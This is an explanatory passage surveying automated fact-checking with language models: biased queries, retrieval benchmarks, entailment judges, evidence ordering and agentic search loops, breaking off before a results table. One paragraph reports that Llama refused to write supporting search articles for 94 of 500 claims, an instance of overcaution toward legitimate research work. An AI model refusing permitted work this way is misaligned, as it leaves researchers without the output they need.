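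A slanted query can also bias search results when reliable pages exist. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, randomly assigned people to search Google for either "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' opinions differed by 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect. The difference was 0.50 when people read answers from ChatGPT instead of Google results, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. An agent may weigh the evidence differently than these participants did, but if it sends the same query to the same search engine, it starts with the same one-sided pages.

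### Better queries

The simplest remedy is to phrase the query as a question. "How much water did Port Ellery lose to leaks in 2023 and 2024?" matches pages that report either a rise or a fall. The query should also leave out any loaded phrases in the claim. For example, a search for forecasts of food shortages is more useful than one for "engineered famine".

A query should identify what the claim is about. The checking agent's prompt in *DailyReport* (2026) forbids queries that omit key details such as the time, place, person or event. In *JointCQ* (2025), a system that writes claims and queries together, queries should also be short, natural and focused on one idea. These aims conflict when a claim contains many details, which is a good reason to write several queries instead of one long one.

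Another remedy is to search deliberately for evidence against the claim. Bakke and Heggelund tested this on HerO, a system that has a model write an imaginary fact-checking article and uses it as the search text. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), they had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B write supporting, refuting and balanced articles for each of 500 AVeriTeC claims. One claim was that Sean Connery wrote to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The supporting article cited a 2008 biography of Jobs by Walter Isaacson, which actually came out in 2011. Such invented details matter less in a search text than in evidence, but they still affect what the search finds.

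The supporting and refuting articles led to quite different evidence, with only 42% of the documents retrieved by either search coming up in both. Yet the share of claims given each verdict differed by at most four percentage points from the standard version of HerO. Bakke and Heggelund conclude that the verdict stage is robust to differences in evidence. That may be too generous, because verdicts on individual claims could have changed in both directions and cancelled out. The judge also labelled two-thirds of all claims refuted, so it may not be relying much on the evidence.

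Llama refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, but refused a refuting article for only two. For example, it would not write in support of the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. A designer who wants evidence from both sides therefore has to check that the model writes both kinds of query.

Using primary sources avoids much of the repetition. A rumour that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022 came from a misreading of a tax law, and reading the law is the way to check it. For Port Ellery, the primary source is the utility's leak records, which are better evidence than ten news articles that repeat its press release.

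Date limits are useful too, but easy to misuse. Trinh and colleagues blocked pages newer than each test set so that their system couldn't use information from after the claims were written. Dates also matter outside tests. Glockner and colleagues found five claims that were false when made but later came true. But a strict limit on publication dates would also exclude corrections, as well as the utility's 2024 figures if it doesn't publish them until 2025. It is usually better to check which period the evidence describes than when it was published.

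### How much retrieval matters

Usmanova and colleagues compared nine models on four datasets, measuring both the evidence search and the verdicts. The models were a random guesser, two simple classifiers that use word counts, two small neural networks trained on each dataset, two Llama 3.1 models, and the two best systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, AIC CTU and SANCTUARY. Both contest systems search with learned vectors. The table shows the share of the annotated evidence that each search method returned in its first five results.

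| Dataset | Claims and evidence | TF-IDF | BM25 | SANCTUARY | AIC CTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | claims by experts, 5,183 biomedical abstracts | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| ClimateFEVER | climate claims, 5,240 Wikipedia passages | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| ClimateCheck | social media posts, 394,269 scientific abstracts | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| AVeriTeC | claims from fact-checkers, 32,818 web pages | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

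Vector search does much better than word matching on SciFact, where "inhibits" in a claim may be "suppresses" in the abstract. Word matching does better on AVeriTeC. Usmanova and colleagues say this is because claims and evidence on the open web tend to share wording. Their scoring may be part of the reason too, because they counted an AVeriTeC document as found if its wording was similar enough to the annotated questions and answers, which could favour word matching.

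Both leads also hold only when the search stops at five results. With 20 results, TF-IDF finds 0.81 of the evidence on SciFact, compared with 0.75 for AIC CTU. On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY reaches 0.17, while TF-IDF stays at 0.13. A system with a good reranker can start with a long list, so the score at five results matters less for it.

ClimateCheck is hard for every method. Its claims are posts like "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis", which may share no words with the abstract that supports them. On average, a claim and its evidence share only 4.7% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 12.2% on ClimateFEVER.

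To see what retrieval does to the verdicts, Usmanova and colleagues gave the two Llama models the same claims with and without passages found by BM25:

| Dataset | Llama 8B: no evidence | Llama 8B: BM25 | Llama 70B: no evidence | Llama 70B: BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 31.0% | 52.6% | 64.0% | 70.8% |
| SciFact | 46.0% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 47.3% |
| ClimateFEVER | 39.0% | 42.9% | 24.0% | 44.2% |
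| ClimateCheck | 52.6% | 28.2% | 53.9% | 34.5% |

On ClimateCheck, both models gave much worse verdicts with the evidence than without it. A simple classifier given only the words of the claim scored 60.2%, beating both models.

Replacing retrieved evidence with annotated evidence raised the accuracy of the Llama models by 14 to 22 points, depending on the dataset. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck and that improving it would help more than switching to a better judge. This fits three of the datasets well. On ClimateCheck, however, a gain of 14 or 15 points over the BM25 results would still leave both models below their scores without evidence. The comparison is rough, because the gains from annotated evidence were measured against TF-IDF results, but it suggests that better retrieval alone wouldn't solve the problem on ClimateCheck, where something in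 the wording of the claims gives away the verdict.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, showed the same pattern. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, its accuracy was 81.0% without evidence, 38.1% with passages found by TF-IDF, and 87.3% with annotated evidence. On 55 ClimateCheck claims, the figures were 69.1%, 60.0% and 70.9%, in the same order. When the model could ask for a second search, its accuracy with retrieved passages rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on AVeriTeC but fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on ClimateCheck.

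With retrieved evidence, Opus scored far below Llama 70B's 70.8% on AVeriTeC, which is odd for such a strong model, even allowing for the small sample. Perhaps Opus kept to the passages and answered "not enough information" when they were irrelevant, while Llama answered from memory. Opus's answers would then count as errors, although this is what a judge should do. The score of 81.0% without evidence probably also depends a lot on memory, since the claims and their verdicts had been public for years.

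Whole systems rank differently from one dataset to the next. SANCTUARY had the best macro-F1 on SciFact, 0.70, but only 0.31 on ClimateCheck, slightly below random guessing. AIC CTU won the AVeriTeC contest and still beats SANCTUARY there by 0.54 to 0.22 on the contest's own score, which requires adequate evidence, but SANCTUARY gets more of the verdicts right, 70.9% against 60.6%. On the other three datasets, SANCTUARY leads on the contest's score too, and AIC CTU scores zero on ClimateCheck. Someone choosing a system should test it on claims and sources like their own. Usmanova and colleagues treat gaps below five points as noise, because two Claude models reviewed 40 errors and both classed 38% as annotator mistakes or debatable cases.

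Pavlíček and colleagues show that a drop in accuracy after a harder search isn't always due to missing evidence. They used Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion parameters, to judge 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. The model worked first with small collections of annotated evidence and then with the full collections, where accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC.

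For the two Wikipedia datasets, though, the judge was right on 101 of the 128 claims that had annotated evidence, as many as with the small collections. The loss came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", where the judge was right on 49 with the small collections but only 14 with the full Wikipedia. The small collections often held nothing on the subject of such a claim. The full Wikipedia nearly always has a related page, and the judge treated related pages as if they settled the claim. A better search engine won't fix that, and might make it worse by finding pages that look more relevant.

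On AVeriTeC, by contrast, missing evidence is a plausible cause of the fall, although other pages may have contained the same facts as the missing ones. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 claims. The stored collection contained all the cited pages for only 39 of those claims, and the full set reached the judge for just six.

### When the search finds nothing

Sometimes there is no evidence against a false claim. Glockner and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. If this were true, reliable sources would probably report it. Since it is false, nobody had any reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the assumption that the vaccines used squalene, an oil from sharks, and showing that the assumption was wrong.

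Glockner and colleagues then looked at how the fact-checking organisations PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false or misleading claims:

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the reasoning or source behind it did not support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that directly contradicted it | 20 |
| Traced it to an unreliable source, such as a satirical site | 14 |
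| Pointed out that no trusted evidence supported it | 5 |
| Relied entirely on experts | 1 |

A system that only compares the claim with the evidence can handle the 20 claims in the second row. For the 49 in the first and third rows, it also needs information about where the claim came from. A text about squalene helps the reader judge the claim only if the reader knows that the claim depends on it. No comparable official statistics existed for checking the claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate. Fact-checkers refuted it by tracing it to a request written for a US aid agency ten years earlier.

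The figures are for claims that professionals chose to check, which are often rumours. When an ordinary statement in a company report or an encyclopedia is wrong, there is more likely to be a record that contradicts it. For rumours, a system should therefore search for the origin of the claim as well as its subject, which requires it to keep the speaker, the date and any links. Finding the origin isn't always enough. In the tests by Pavlíček and colleagues, the judge had evidence that four claims came from satirical or fabricated news sites, but it did not label them refuted because the passages didn't cover the events themselves.

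An empty search can mean that the claim is false, that nobody recorded the fact, that the record is behind a paywall or in a printed book, or that the search missed it. Walden and colleagues found that the accessible text of the cited sources didn't support 26.5% of the claims they checked in the body of Wikipedia biographies. Many of the articles also rely on books and paywalled sources that programs and most readers can't open. A system's own filters may also leave a search empty. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025), a web search found no evidence for 667 claims after the researchers had excluded fact-checking sites and any snippet with words like "debunk".

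Finding no evidence for a claim is a stronger reason to doubt it when the search would probably have found evidence if the claim were true. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a search would never find support for it if it were false. If the search would find support for a true claim 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that the claim is true to 9%. If it would find support only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%. The death of half a million sharks would leave traces in the news, while a small town's decision to repair one pipe might not, so finding nothing is stronger evidence against the first claim.

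Language models tend to confuse evidence that doesn't mention a claim with evidence against it. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a model, the judge's prompt has a strict rule that silence in the evidence never means "refuted". Without the rule, according to *LLMpedia*, a judge calls too many claims false.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) allows an exception when a source is complete for exactly the question asked. The absence of information in that source can then justify a negative answer. If the full record of the Port Ellery council's votes in 2024 contains no vote on water meters, the council held no such vote that year. A selection of the minutes or a complete record for 2023 wouldn't show this. Web search results are almost never complete in this sense, so an agent has to find a register, a full transcript or an official list before it can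 use absence as evidence.

If there is no such source, the system should at least say so. For medical claims, *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) recommends telling the patient that the search found no relevant evidence and suggesting a related claim that can be checked. If there is no such claim, the system should abstain.

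## Judging whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim

If the search finds something, the best few passages go to the judge, which may be a small model trained for this one task or a general language model that follows written instructions. Cost is one reason to use a small model. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, checking an answer with GPT-4 can easily cost over ten times as much as writing it, because the checker has to run many times for one answer.

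### Small models trained for entailment

The first small judges were textual entailment models, trained on pairs of sentences to give the probability that the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. These models did badly on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes one that was given a whole document and a three-sentence summary together. It gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence.

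To fix this, they compared every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary and kept the best score for each summary sentence. In this example the best scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, with the lowest score identifying the unsupported sentence. AlignScore, from 2023, does the same with longer pieces of text. It splits the document into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), finds the best-scoring chunk for each sentence it is checking, and averages the scores, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024).

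*MiniCheck* kept the small model but made the training examples harder. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together. It then wrote one document that contained both sentences and another that left one out. The two documents are about the same subject, but only the first supports the claim, so a model can't learn to answer by subject alone. The researchers trained on 14,000 examples made this way or a similar way, plus 21,000 older ones. The resulting 770-million-parameter model scored 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combined ten existing datasets at the time. GPT-4 scored 75.3% and AlignScore 70.4%. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

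These scores are balanced accuracy over two labels, supported and unsupported. "Unsupported" covers both refuted claims and claims without enough information.

Small models can do much worse outside the fields they were trained on. In *FISCAL* (2025), a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters recognised only 58% of the supported claims in a finance dataset. After more training on financial documents, it recognised 85%.

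In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which pick an answer from a fixed list and give its probability but write no text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November, with averages between 78.5% and 79.5%. That is only about four points above GPT-4's score from 2024, although the benchmark has since gained an eleventh dataset. Other new models explain their answers. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a small model to write a few steps of reasoning before it answers yes or no, and *InFi-Check* (2026) trains one to name the type of error and the sentences it relied on.

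### General language models as judges

A general model needs no special training, but its accuracy depends on the prompt. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Good Fact Checkers*, gave GPT-3.5 claims from AVeriTeC with their evidence. With a plain prompt, it got 56.6% of the verdicts right. Defining the task or adding "Think step by step" raised this to between 63% and 72%. One worked example also helped a lot, while three were only slightly better than one. The prompt in *WiCE* (2023) combines three examples with a request for an explanation before the verdict, and offers the label "partially supported" for claims that the evidence proves only in part.

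Current general models and decision models get similar scores but make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a decision model that costs 187 times less to run, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracy was 73.8% and 73.3%, a difference too small to show which is better. Astra accepted fewer of the unsupported claims (14%, compared with 23% for Jev) but rejected more of the supported ones (about 27%, compared with 18%). More reasoning effort raised Astra's score by only 0.3 points, though it was prompted to output only the label.

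Hobbs and Hinson, who sell a checker that combines several models, saw the same pattern. Two decision models accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught 67% of unsupported ones, while a general model accepted about 80% of supported claims and caught about 80% of unsupported ones. Someone checking a medical leaflet would probably prefer the general model because it misses fewer unsupported claims. An editor with thousands of mostly correct sentences might not, because it also raises more false alarms, which take time and lead people to ignore the checker.

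### The usual rule for long documents

Most judges that score passages separately use the rule from *SummaC*:

score(claim, document) = maximum over passages of P(passage entails claim)

If the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5, the document supports the claim. This works when one passage contains the whole proof, which *MiniCheck* states as an explicit assumption. Take the claim "In 2024 the Port Ellery water utility cut leaks by a fifth", with invented probabilities:

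| What the judge reads | P(entails the claim) |
|---|---|
| A: "The Port Ellery water utility lost 1.0 million cubic metres to leaks in 2023." | 0.04 |
| B: "The Port Ellery water utility lost 0.8 million cubic metres to leaks in 2024." | 0.07 |
| A and B together | 0.96 |

The maximum score over A and B is 0.07, so the rule rejects a claim that the document proves. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a passage about the utility's new offices might also score 0.07. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) reports the same failure on questions that require several passages to answer.

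The simplest remedy is to give the judge the passages together. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead cuts each document into as many as 31 overlapping chunks of different sizes, so that neighbouring sentences share at least one chunk.

The rule can also accept claims it should not, since every extra passage is another chance for a false match. If a judge wrongly finds entailment in 2% of passages, and its mistakes are independent, it will make at least one such mistake in 18% of ten-passage documents and 55% of forty-passage ones. The maximum also ignores any passage that contradicts the claim. If a page reports a figure and withdraws it two paragraphs later, the score depends only on the paragraph that reports the figure.

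### Typical errors

In each of these invented cases, a careless judge would answer "supported":

| Error | Claim | Passage | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | All homes in Port Ellery have a water meter. | "All homes built in Port Ellery since 2010 have a water meter." | not enough information |
| Changed quantity | The utility replaced 40 km of pipe in 2023. | "The utility replaced 14 km of pipe in 2023." | refuted |
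| Correlation read as cause | Higher prices made Port Ellery use less water. | "Water use fell by 11% in the year after prices rose." | not enough information |
| Quotation taken as endorsement | The new treatment plant is unsafe. | "'The new treatment plant is unsafe,' said a councillor who had voted against it." | not enough information |
| Same topic, no proof | The council approved a new reservoir in 2024. | "The council discussed a new reservoir at three meetings in 2024." | not enough information |
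| Misleading omission | The utility has charged the same price per cubic metre since 2022. | "The price per cubic metre has not changed since 2022, but the fixed monthly fee doubled in 2024." | conflicting evidence, in AVeriTeC's broad sense |

A wrong detail is easiest to miss in a long text that is otherwise correct. LLM-AggreFact includes 57 unsupported news summaries, with errors such as a wrong date or two sides swapped. One of the decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested caught 21 of them when it judged each summary as a whole. Their own system, which also checks the parts of a summary separately, caught 33.

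A simple software rule for comparing numbers can do more harm than good. Hobbs and Hinson's rule caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Software does better when a claim can be checked by calculation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which takes figures from companies' filed data and passes the arithmetic to a program that solves it exactly. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

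Badly worded questions can cause the same-topic error. *Verification Without Sufficiency* warns that an entailment model asked whether "this text contains information about" something will only detect whether the text is on that topic. The hypothesis given to the model should be the claim itself.

Models may learn the quotation error partly from training pairs like the one in the 2005 entailment contest where a government's claim counted as proof.

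A judge can understand every word of a claim and still miss a misleading omission. *SoK* says such omissions mislead because readers infer more from a sentence than the evidence supports. Someone told only that the price per cubic metre hasn't changed will probably conclude that bills haven't gone up. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews that are factually correct but mislead by omission. To catch these omissions, a judge has to work out what a reader would conclude from the claim and check that conclusion too.

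Guarding against all these errors can make a judge too strict. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted only 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, while one of its component models accepted 88%. In a sample of its mistakes, the system had rejected some claims that were fair paraphrases and others over a trivial missing detail.

### Passages that match parts of a claim

*The Warrant Gap*, the study by Dey and Collomosse that measured the harm done by rigid splitting, is mainly about correct verdicts for which the passage the system cites, the "warrant", doesn't justify the claim. The passage may share names with the claim but describe another event. Or several documents may each match one part of the claim, though no single event they describe fits all of it. For example, one document might say that the Port Ellery utility replaced pipes in 2021, and another that a different utility cut its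 leaks in 2024.

To measure the gap, Dey and Collomosse used a separate entailment model to check whether the cited text for each "supported" verdict entailed the full claim. They tested three small open models on four datasets. With a plain prompt, the share of "supported" verdicts that passed ranged from 30% to 69%, and exceeded 50% in only two of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Even Qwen3 14B, a larger model that got 95.1% of FEVER verdicts right on a held-out part of the data, had only 55.3% of its "supported" verdicts pass.

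These shares probably exaggerate the problem. On FEVER and a set of scientific claims, where the models saw only the sentence annotators had chosen as evidence, the check passed 58.5% of the correct "supported" verdicts from plain prompts. Some models may have cited too little of the sentence, or the check may have missed valid support. When a verdict passed, it was correct 98% of the time. The measure is therefore better for comparing systems than for estimating how many verdicts lack support. A system can also score well on it by rarely answering "supported", so Dey and Collomosse always report it next to accuracy.

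Their own method splits a claim into slots, and they then added a last step that rechecks the result against the whole claim. In this step, an entailment model scores every run of three sentences in the evidence against the claim. The step then applies fixed thresholds to keep the verdict, withdraw a weak "supported" or restore one that the system had missed. This raised the share of justified verdicts in 10 of the 12 combinations. Accuracy rose in nine, though only three of those gains were statistically clear. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset with several documents per claim, the share of justified verdicts rose from 65.9% to 86.6% and accuracy from 70.5% to 73.7%.

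The last step mostly removed evidence pieced together from unrelated documents. Verdicts based on evidence about the wrong person or the wrong property remained common, because the last step can't add a passage that an earlier step didn't select.

### When memory and evidence disagree

A judge may also answer from memory and ignore the passage. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for this. They first asked each model about a claim several times without evidence, and counted the model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. They then showed it accurate evidence if that verdict was wrong and false evidence if it was right. GPT-4o had made the false evidence by swapping names or reversing the meaning of the original. The table gives the results for confident verdicts.

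| Model | Kept a right verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict after accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% |

No model corrected even half of its confident mistakes. All seven did better when their first answers had varied, and DeepSeek-V3 then corrected 67%.

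Sun and colleagues count it as a success when a model resists false evidence. That makes sense if the judge's job is to find out what is true, but not if its job is only to report what the passage supports. The results in the second column are poor for either job. Llama 3 8B's results are also strange, since it followed false evidence 70% of the time and accurate evidence only 31%. This may be because the false passages, which GPT-4o wrote to contradict the originals, were more direct than the real ones.

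Models were sometimes more willing to accept news about events after their training. When given evidence for true claims about such events, Llama 3 8B still misjudged only 3% of the claims it had first got wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still misjudged 74%. Because all these claims were true, a model that readily says "supported" would do well without reading the evidence carefully.

Larger models seem to do better. Sun and colleagues score models by how much more often evidence corrects them than misleads them, and Llama 3 8B scored −0.66 while the 70B version scored 0.50. They did not test the strongest models of 2026. They also propose asking a model the same question several times with and without the evidence, and relying on its memory only when the answers without evidence are clearly more consistent. When half the evidence was accurate and half was false, this method was 57% to 63%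 accurate across six models, not far above guessing.

If a judge is supposed to rely on the passages, you can test whether it does by changing one fact in a passage and running the judge again. If the verdict stays the same when it should change, the judge isn't using the evidence.

### How much evidence to show, and in what order

Giving the judge all the passages together avoids splitting a proof, but long prompts cause other problems. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, kept the evidence for each claim in one block and surrounded it with irrelevant text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They tested prompts of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, with the evidence at 11 positions from the beginning to the end. Five open models judged claims from three datasets as supported or refuted.

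Accuracy was generally highest with the evidence at the beginning or end, and longer prompts usually lowered it. On FEVEROUS, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, Qwen2.5 7B got these results:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claim only | 62% |
| Claim and evidence, no filler | 82% |
| Evidence at the beginning of the filler | 69–75% |
| Evidence in the middle | 52–63% |
| Evidence at the end | 67–76% |

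The ranges cover the four prompt lengths. In the worst case, a model with the right evidence in the middle of its prompt scored ten points lower than with no evidence. The larger Qwen3 32B varied much less, scoring between 70% and 84% on the same dataset at every position and length.

Even a large model can judge claims less accurately when the evidence is inside a long prompt. On climate claims, Llama 3.1 70B was 83% accurate without evidence and 84% with evidence alone. Its accuracy fell to 44% when the evidence came four-fifths of the way through an 8,000-token prompt.

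Text about llamas is easy to recognise as irrelevant. A real search might do more damage, because it can return passages that are on the right subject but prove nothing. Newer models may cope better with long prompts, but until someone has tested the model in question, it is safer to show it a few passages, put the strongest first, and rerun important claims with the passages in a different order. If the verdict changes, that is a good reason to send the claim to a person.

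### Why the undecided labels are the hardest

A judge can answer "supported" or "refuted" once it finds one sufficient proof, but to answer "not enough information" it must consider everything it has read and conclude that none of it is sufficient. The passages will usually look relevant, because the search engine chose them for that reason. Whether evidence is sufficient also depends on how much background knowledge the judge may use, as in FEVER's example about Shakira.

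The wording of the labels can make this harder. Cao and colleagues let the model choose between "supported", "refuted" and "irrelevant". A report that the council discussed a reservoir is relevant to the claim that it approved one, but neither supports nor refutes it, so none of the three labels fits. Many judges are also trained or tested without this distinction. MiniCheck's training merges "refuted" with "not enough information", and the experiments on memory and prompt length left out undecided claims.

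"Conflicting evidence" requires the judge to find two proofs that point in opposite directions, and taking the maximum entailment score hides one of them. *Decomposed Entailment* finds the passage that most strongly supports the claim and, separately, the one that most strongly contradicts it, then subtracts the second score from the first. With invented scores, this is what the subtraction loses:

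| Best support | Best contradiction | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.92 | supported |
| 0.04 | 0.92 | −0.88 | refuted |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | not enough information |
| 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 | conflicting evidence |

The last two rows have the same difference between their two scores, so a system that wants all four verdicts should keep both scores. Even then, two passages may only seem to conflict because they cover different years or count different things, as when one water figure includes private wells and the other doesn't. A claim that misleads by omission gets the same scores as an ordinary supported claim.

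### An instruction for the judge

Do Rosario and Atef told both of their judges, Jev and Astra, to use only the evidence and to reject a claim if any important part was missing, contradicted, exaggerated, or wrong about a number or date. Before publishing, they noticed that only Jev's prompt mentioned wrong names, so they corrected Astra's and ran it again. A judge's prompt should therefore list the errors to check for. The prompt below does this and also asks for quotations before the verdict and a final check of the whole claim. It should be tested on claims with known verdicts before use.

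An agent judging a claim should use only the numbered passages it is given, not its own knowledge of the subject, even if it thinks a passage is wrong. It should first list the details the claim depends on, which are names, actions, quantities, dates, places, and words such as "all", "only" or "because". For each detail, it should quote the words that confirm or contradict it, or write "none", combining passages only if they concern the same people, event and period. It should check each number with its unit and date, but accept rounding and fair paraphrase. A passage that reports what someone said proves only that they said it, and two things happening together does not prove that one caused the other. The agent should also look for passages that contradict the claim, and if two passages disagree, check whether they cover the same period and measure the same thing. It should then state what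 an ordinary reader would conclude from the claim, and whether anything in the passages makes that conclusion wrong. Finally, it should reread the whole claim next to its quotations and choose one of four verdicts. The verdict is "supported" if the quotations together establish the whole claim, "refuted" if at least one important part cannot be true if the passages are right, and "not enough information" if the passages settle the claim neither way, even if they are about the same subject. The verdict is "conflicting evidence" if passages about the same thing disagree, or if the claim is accurate but leaves out something that would change the reader's conclusion.

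## Letting an agent run the search and decide when to stop

A simple pipeline stops when its judge returns "not enough information", even if another search would have found the evidence. An agent can write a new query based on what it has just read and keep searching until it has enough evidence or has used up its budget.

### The loop

Most fact-checking agents run some version of this loop:

```
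record = the claim and its date
repeat until the budget is spent:
    action = model chooses: search, open, compute or answer
    if action is "answer":
        return the verdict and the evidence
    result = run the action
    add the action, the result and its source to the record
return the verdict that the record supports
```

"Search" sends a query to a search engine, "open" fetches a page from the results, and "compute" runs a short program, for example to turn two crash rates into a percentage. The model reads the record before every action. It usually decides for itself whether the evidence is sufficient, without a separate test, and stops by answering. The budget, a limit on actions or rounds, ensures that the loop ends.

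A fixed sequence of steps isn't always worse than an agent. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on FEVER and three collections of questions. It scored how near the top each system ranked the right documents, with 100 as a perfect score. On FEVER, searching for the claim as it stood scored 66, a pipeline that always rewrote the query scored 81, and an agent that could rewrite it freely scored 83. Most of the gain came from rewriting the query, which doesn't require an agent.

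On two of the other collections, a pipeline that reranked its search results scored 49.5, while an agent that could search again scored 43.9. The agent searched again only 10% of the time, and 53% of the documents it then found were ones it had already retrieved.

The agent was also bad at deciding whether to search. In a mix of FEVER claims and requests that needed no search, it searched for only 49% of the claims, so it must have skipped searches that it needed. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the low score to unnecessary searches, but a system that always searches would score 100% on this measure.

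### When FIRE and DEFAME stop

*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) bases the decision to stop searching on the model's confidence. At each step, the system prompts the model for either a final answer or another query. If the model writes a query, the system adds the Google results to the evidence and prompts it again. If the model reaches the search limit without answering, a final prompt requires a verdict of true or false.

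FIRE starts with no evidence, so a confident model can answer without searching. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did this for most of the claims in one dataset. Skipping searches makes FIRE cheap. For 559 claims, it cost $0.14 to run GPT-4o mini and $0.20 for the searches. SAFE, which runs a fixed number of searches for every claim, cost $0.43 for the same model and $2.93 for the searches, with broadly similar F1 scores.

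When Xie and colleagues forced the model to search at least twice, search costs doubled on another set of 631 claims and the F1 score for false claims fell from 0.67 to 0.64. They conclude that most claims need little searching and that extra results can add noise. But they suspect that two of their datasets consist mostly of common knowledge, so the result may not hold for a new rumour or a small town's water records. A verdict reached without searching also leaves the reader no evidence to check. Of the 135 errors Xie and colleagues examined, 16 came from mistakes in the model's memory and 30 from missing, incomplete or inaccurate evidence.

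DEFAME, which Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024) built to check claims with both text and images, uses a different stopping rule. It plans its searches, runs them, summarises the results, reasons about them and chooses a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", it goes back to planning, for at most three rounds. Any other verdict ends the search, and the system writes its justification.

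They removed parts of this design one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table gives the accuracy on MOCHEG, a dataset of claims with text and image evidence, and on ClaimReview2024+, a set of 300 claims from fact-checks published after GPT-4o's training data ends.

| Version of DEFAME, using GPT-4o | MOCHEG | ClaimReview2024+ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 59.2% | 69.7% |
| One round only | 47.7% | 63.3% |
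| Fixed schedule that uses every tool once | 58.7% | 68.0% |

Letting the agent go back for more evidence raised scores by 6 to 12 points. Letting it choose its tools freely added less than two points but made the system cheaper to run. GPT-4o without any evidence scored only 35.2% on ClaimReview2024+, so for claims this recent, the model's confidence would be a poor reason to skip the search.

### Choosing a tool

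Some agents can use more than web search. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, describes an agent with four tools: a web search, two search engines for research papers, and a program that runs code. The agent is prompted to start with the web, add the paper searches for claims about research, and use code for claims that it can test by calculation. After at most eight rounds, it returns a verdict, a confidence score and a label for the kind of source it relied on. The kinds of source are ranked, with code at the top and the model's memory at the bottom.

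OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran the system and decided when the evidence was sufficient. On 95 claims, it got 87 right and left six undecided. The same model got 93 right with web search alone and 92 with no tools. The full system and the web-search version each gave two wrong verdicts, so the extra tools didn't reduce the number of wrong verdicts. These claims can't show much about the value of tools, because GPT-5.4 got nearly all of them right without any.

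An agent can also search specifically for evidence against the claim, which is one of the eight actions available to the agent in *ToE* (2026). Others search Wikipedia, research papers, social media or fact-checking sites, and one ends the search. The agent can take at most five steps per claim.

### Giving the agent a fact-checker's guidelines

Professional fact-checkers have written guidelines on how to search and when the evidence is good enough. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) into ten files for an agent to consult. They wrote the files with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on subjects such as search queries, statistics and quotations. One file explains when to continue or stop searching, and another, on confirmation bias, requires the agent to search for counter-evidence.

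Their system, SkillCheck, adds these files to DEFAME. Before a step, the model reads a list of the files and picks any that suit the claim and the stage of the work. The system then puts their contents in the prompt, so the model needs no extra training. These were the results on 491 AVeriTeC claims:

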